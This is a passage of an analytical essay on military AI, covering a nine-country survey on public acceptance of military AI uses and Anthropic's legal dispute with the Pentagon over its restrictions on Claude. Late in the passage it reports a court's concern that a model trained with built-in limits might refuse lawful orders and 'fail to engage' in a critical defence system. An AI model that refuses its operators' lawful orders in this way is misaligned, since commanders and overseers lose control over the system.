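The same software could help a government that wanted to hold back, for instance by showing that an adversary's troop movements matched earlier exercises. The administrations that bypassed Congress over Korea, Kosovo and Fordow did so without any known help from a machine. Researchers could test the atrophy argument by following one ministry for several years, before and after it adopts such a system, and recording how often officials challenge a recommendation to use force and how they respond to criticism from allies.

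### What people in nine countries accept

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports one of the broadest surveys on military AI. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people online, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Respondents rated six uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses varied in whether they involved lethal force and how much they left to the machine.

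| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying possible targets for air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting ways to attack during combat |
| Autonomous | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

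Support was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as the machine took over more of the decision. Autonomous killing was the least acceptable use in all nine countries. People otherwise did not distinguish sharply between uses, and the researchers describe opinion as "conditionally permissive".

Survey respondents who expected AI to benefit society were the most likely to support its military use, followed by those with hawkish views on foreign policy. People who rejected machine killing on principle opposed the autonomous weapon but were not much more likely to oppose the other uses. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI supported military AI slightly more, perhaps because they thought it would be dangerous for their country to go without it. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more likely to support military AI.

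The wording may explain part of the gap. Only the item on autonomous killing stated that there would be no human intervention. The lethal item that the researchers class as human in the loop mentioned suggestions but did not say that a person must approve each attack, so some respondents may have imagined less human control than the label implies.

A single survey can show what limits people set, but not whether those limits are changing. Any difference between younger and older respondents could mean either that attitudes are changing or that people change their minds as they age. Jungherr and colleagues finished their fieldwork before the war with Iran and the reports about AI targeting there, so asking the same questions again would let them compare attitudes before and after the war. Their sample leaves out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, whose people have the most direct experience of these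 weapons.

The questions concern which uses are appropriate, not whether a legislature should vote first or how long an officer should spend on each target. The results are therefore good evidence that people still object to machines that kill unsupervised, but almost no evidence about whether they expect to be consulted. They also suggest that the public is more tolerant of software that proposes targets, where officers are most likely to approve targets without exercising judgement.

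### Anthropic's two restrictions

No US statute forbids fully autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 requires that they be reviewed but does not ban them. Anthropic tried to maintain limits through the contracts for its model, Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. The Pentagon's terms of use for Claude had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million under those terms. That autumn, it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

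Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the company was drawing on its knowledge of how its models fail, not second-guessing the military's expertise, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also argued on moral grounds that removing the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

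Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on 24 February 2026, but he objected that other vendors had never raised them and said no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 27 February, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use a wartime production law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The war with Iran began the next day, and US forces used Claude in it.

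The Pentagon's argument has some merit, apart from the threats. Commanders, unlike companies, answer to elected leaders and military law for how they use weapons. If every supplier could add its own conditions, an officer might not know which lawful orders the software would not carry out. Anthropic argues that a manufacturer knows best where its product fails and may decline to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. A customer who disagrees can buy from someone else.

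Two courts have reached different results on essentially the same facts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own vendors. She also found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military had installed it, and that the contract was the only means of enforcing the limits.

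On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the cases involve different statutes. The statute before Judge Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person" and requires no hostile intent.

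MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that Anthropic could build its limits into Claude during training, so that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". That concern does not depend on access after delivery, so Judge Lin's finding does not refute it. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that Congress had meant to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She argued that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

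Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

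The dispute was over whether a supplier can insist on a person's approval before a machine kills, and neither court decided whether a machine may kill without it. A supplier is in a weak position to insist. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and its terms covered only its own model. The terms also let the military use Claude to propose targets to an officer, however briefly the officer looked at them. Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 had already ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so other suppliers will have to accept the clause or give up the work.
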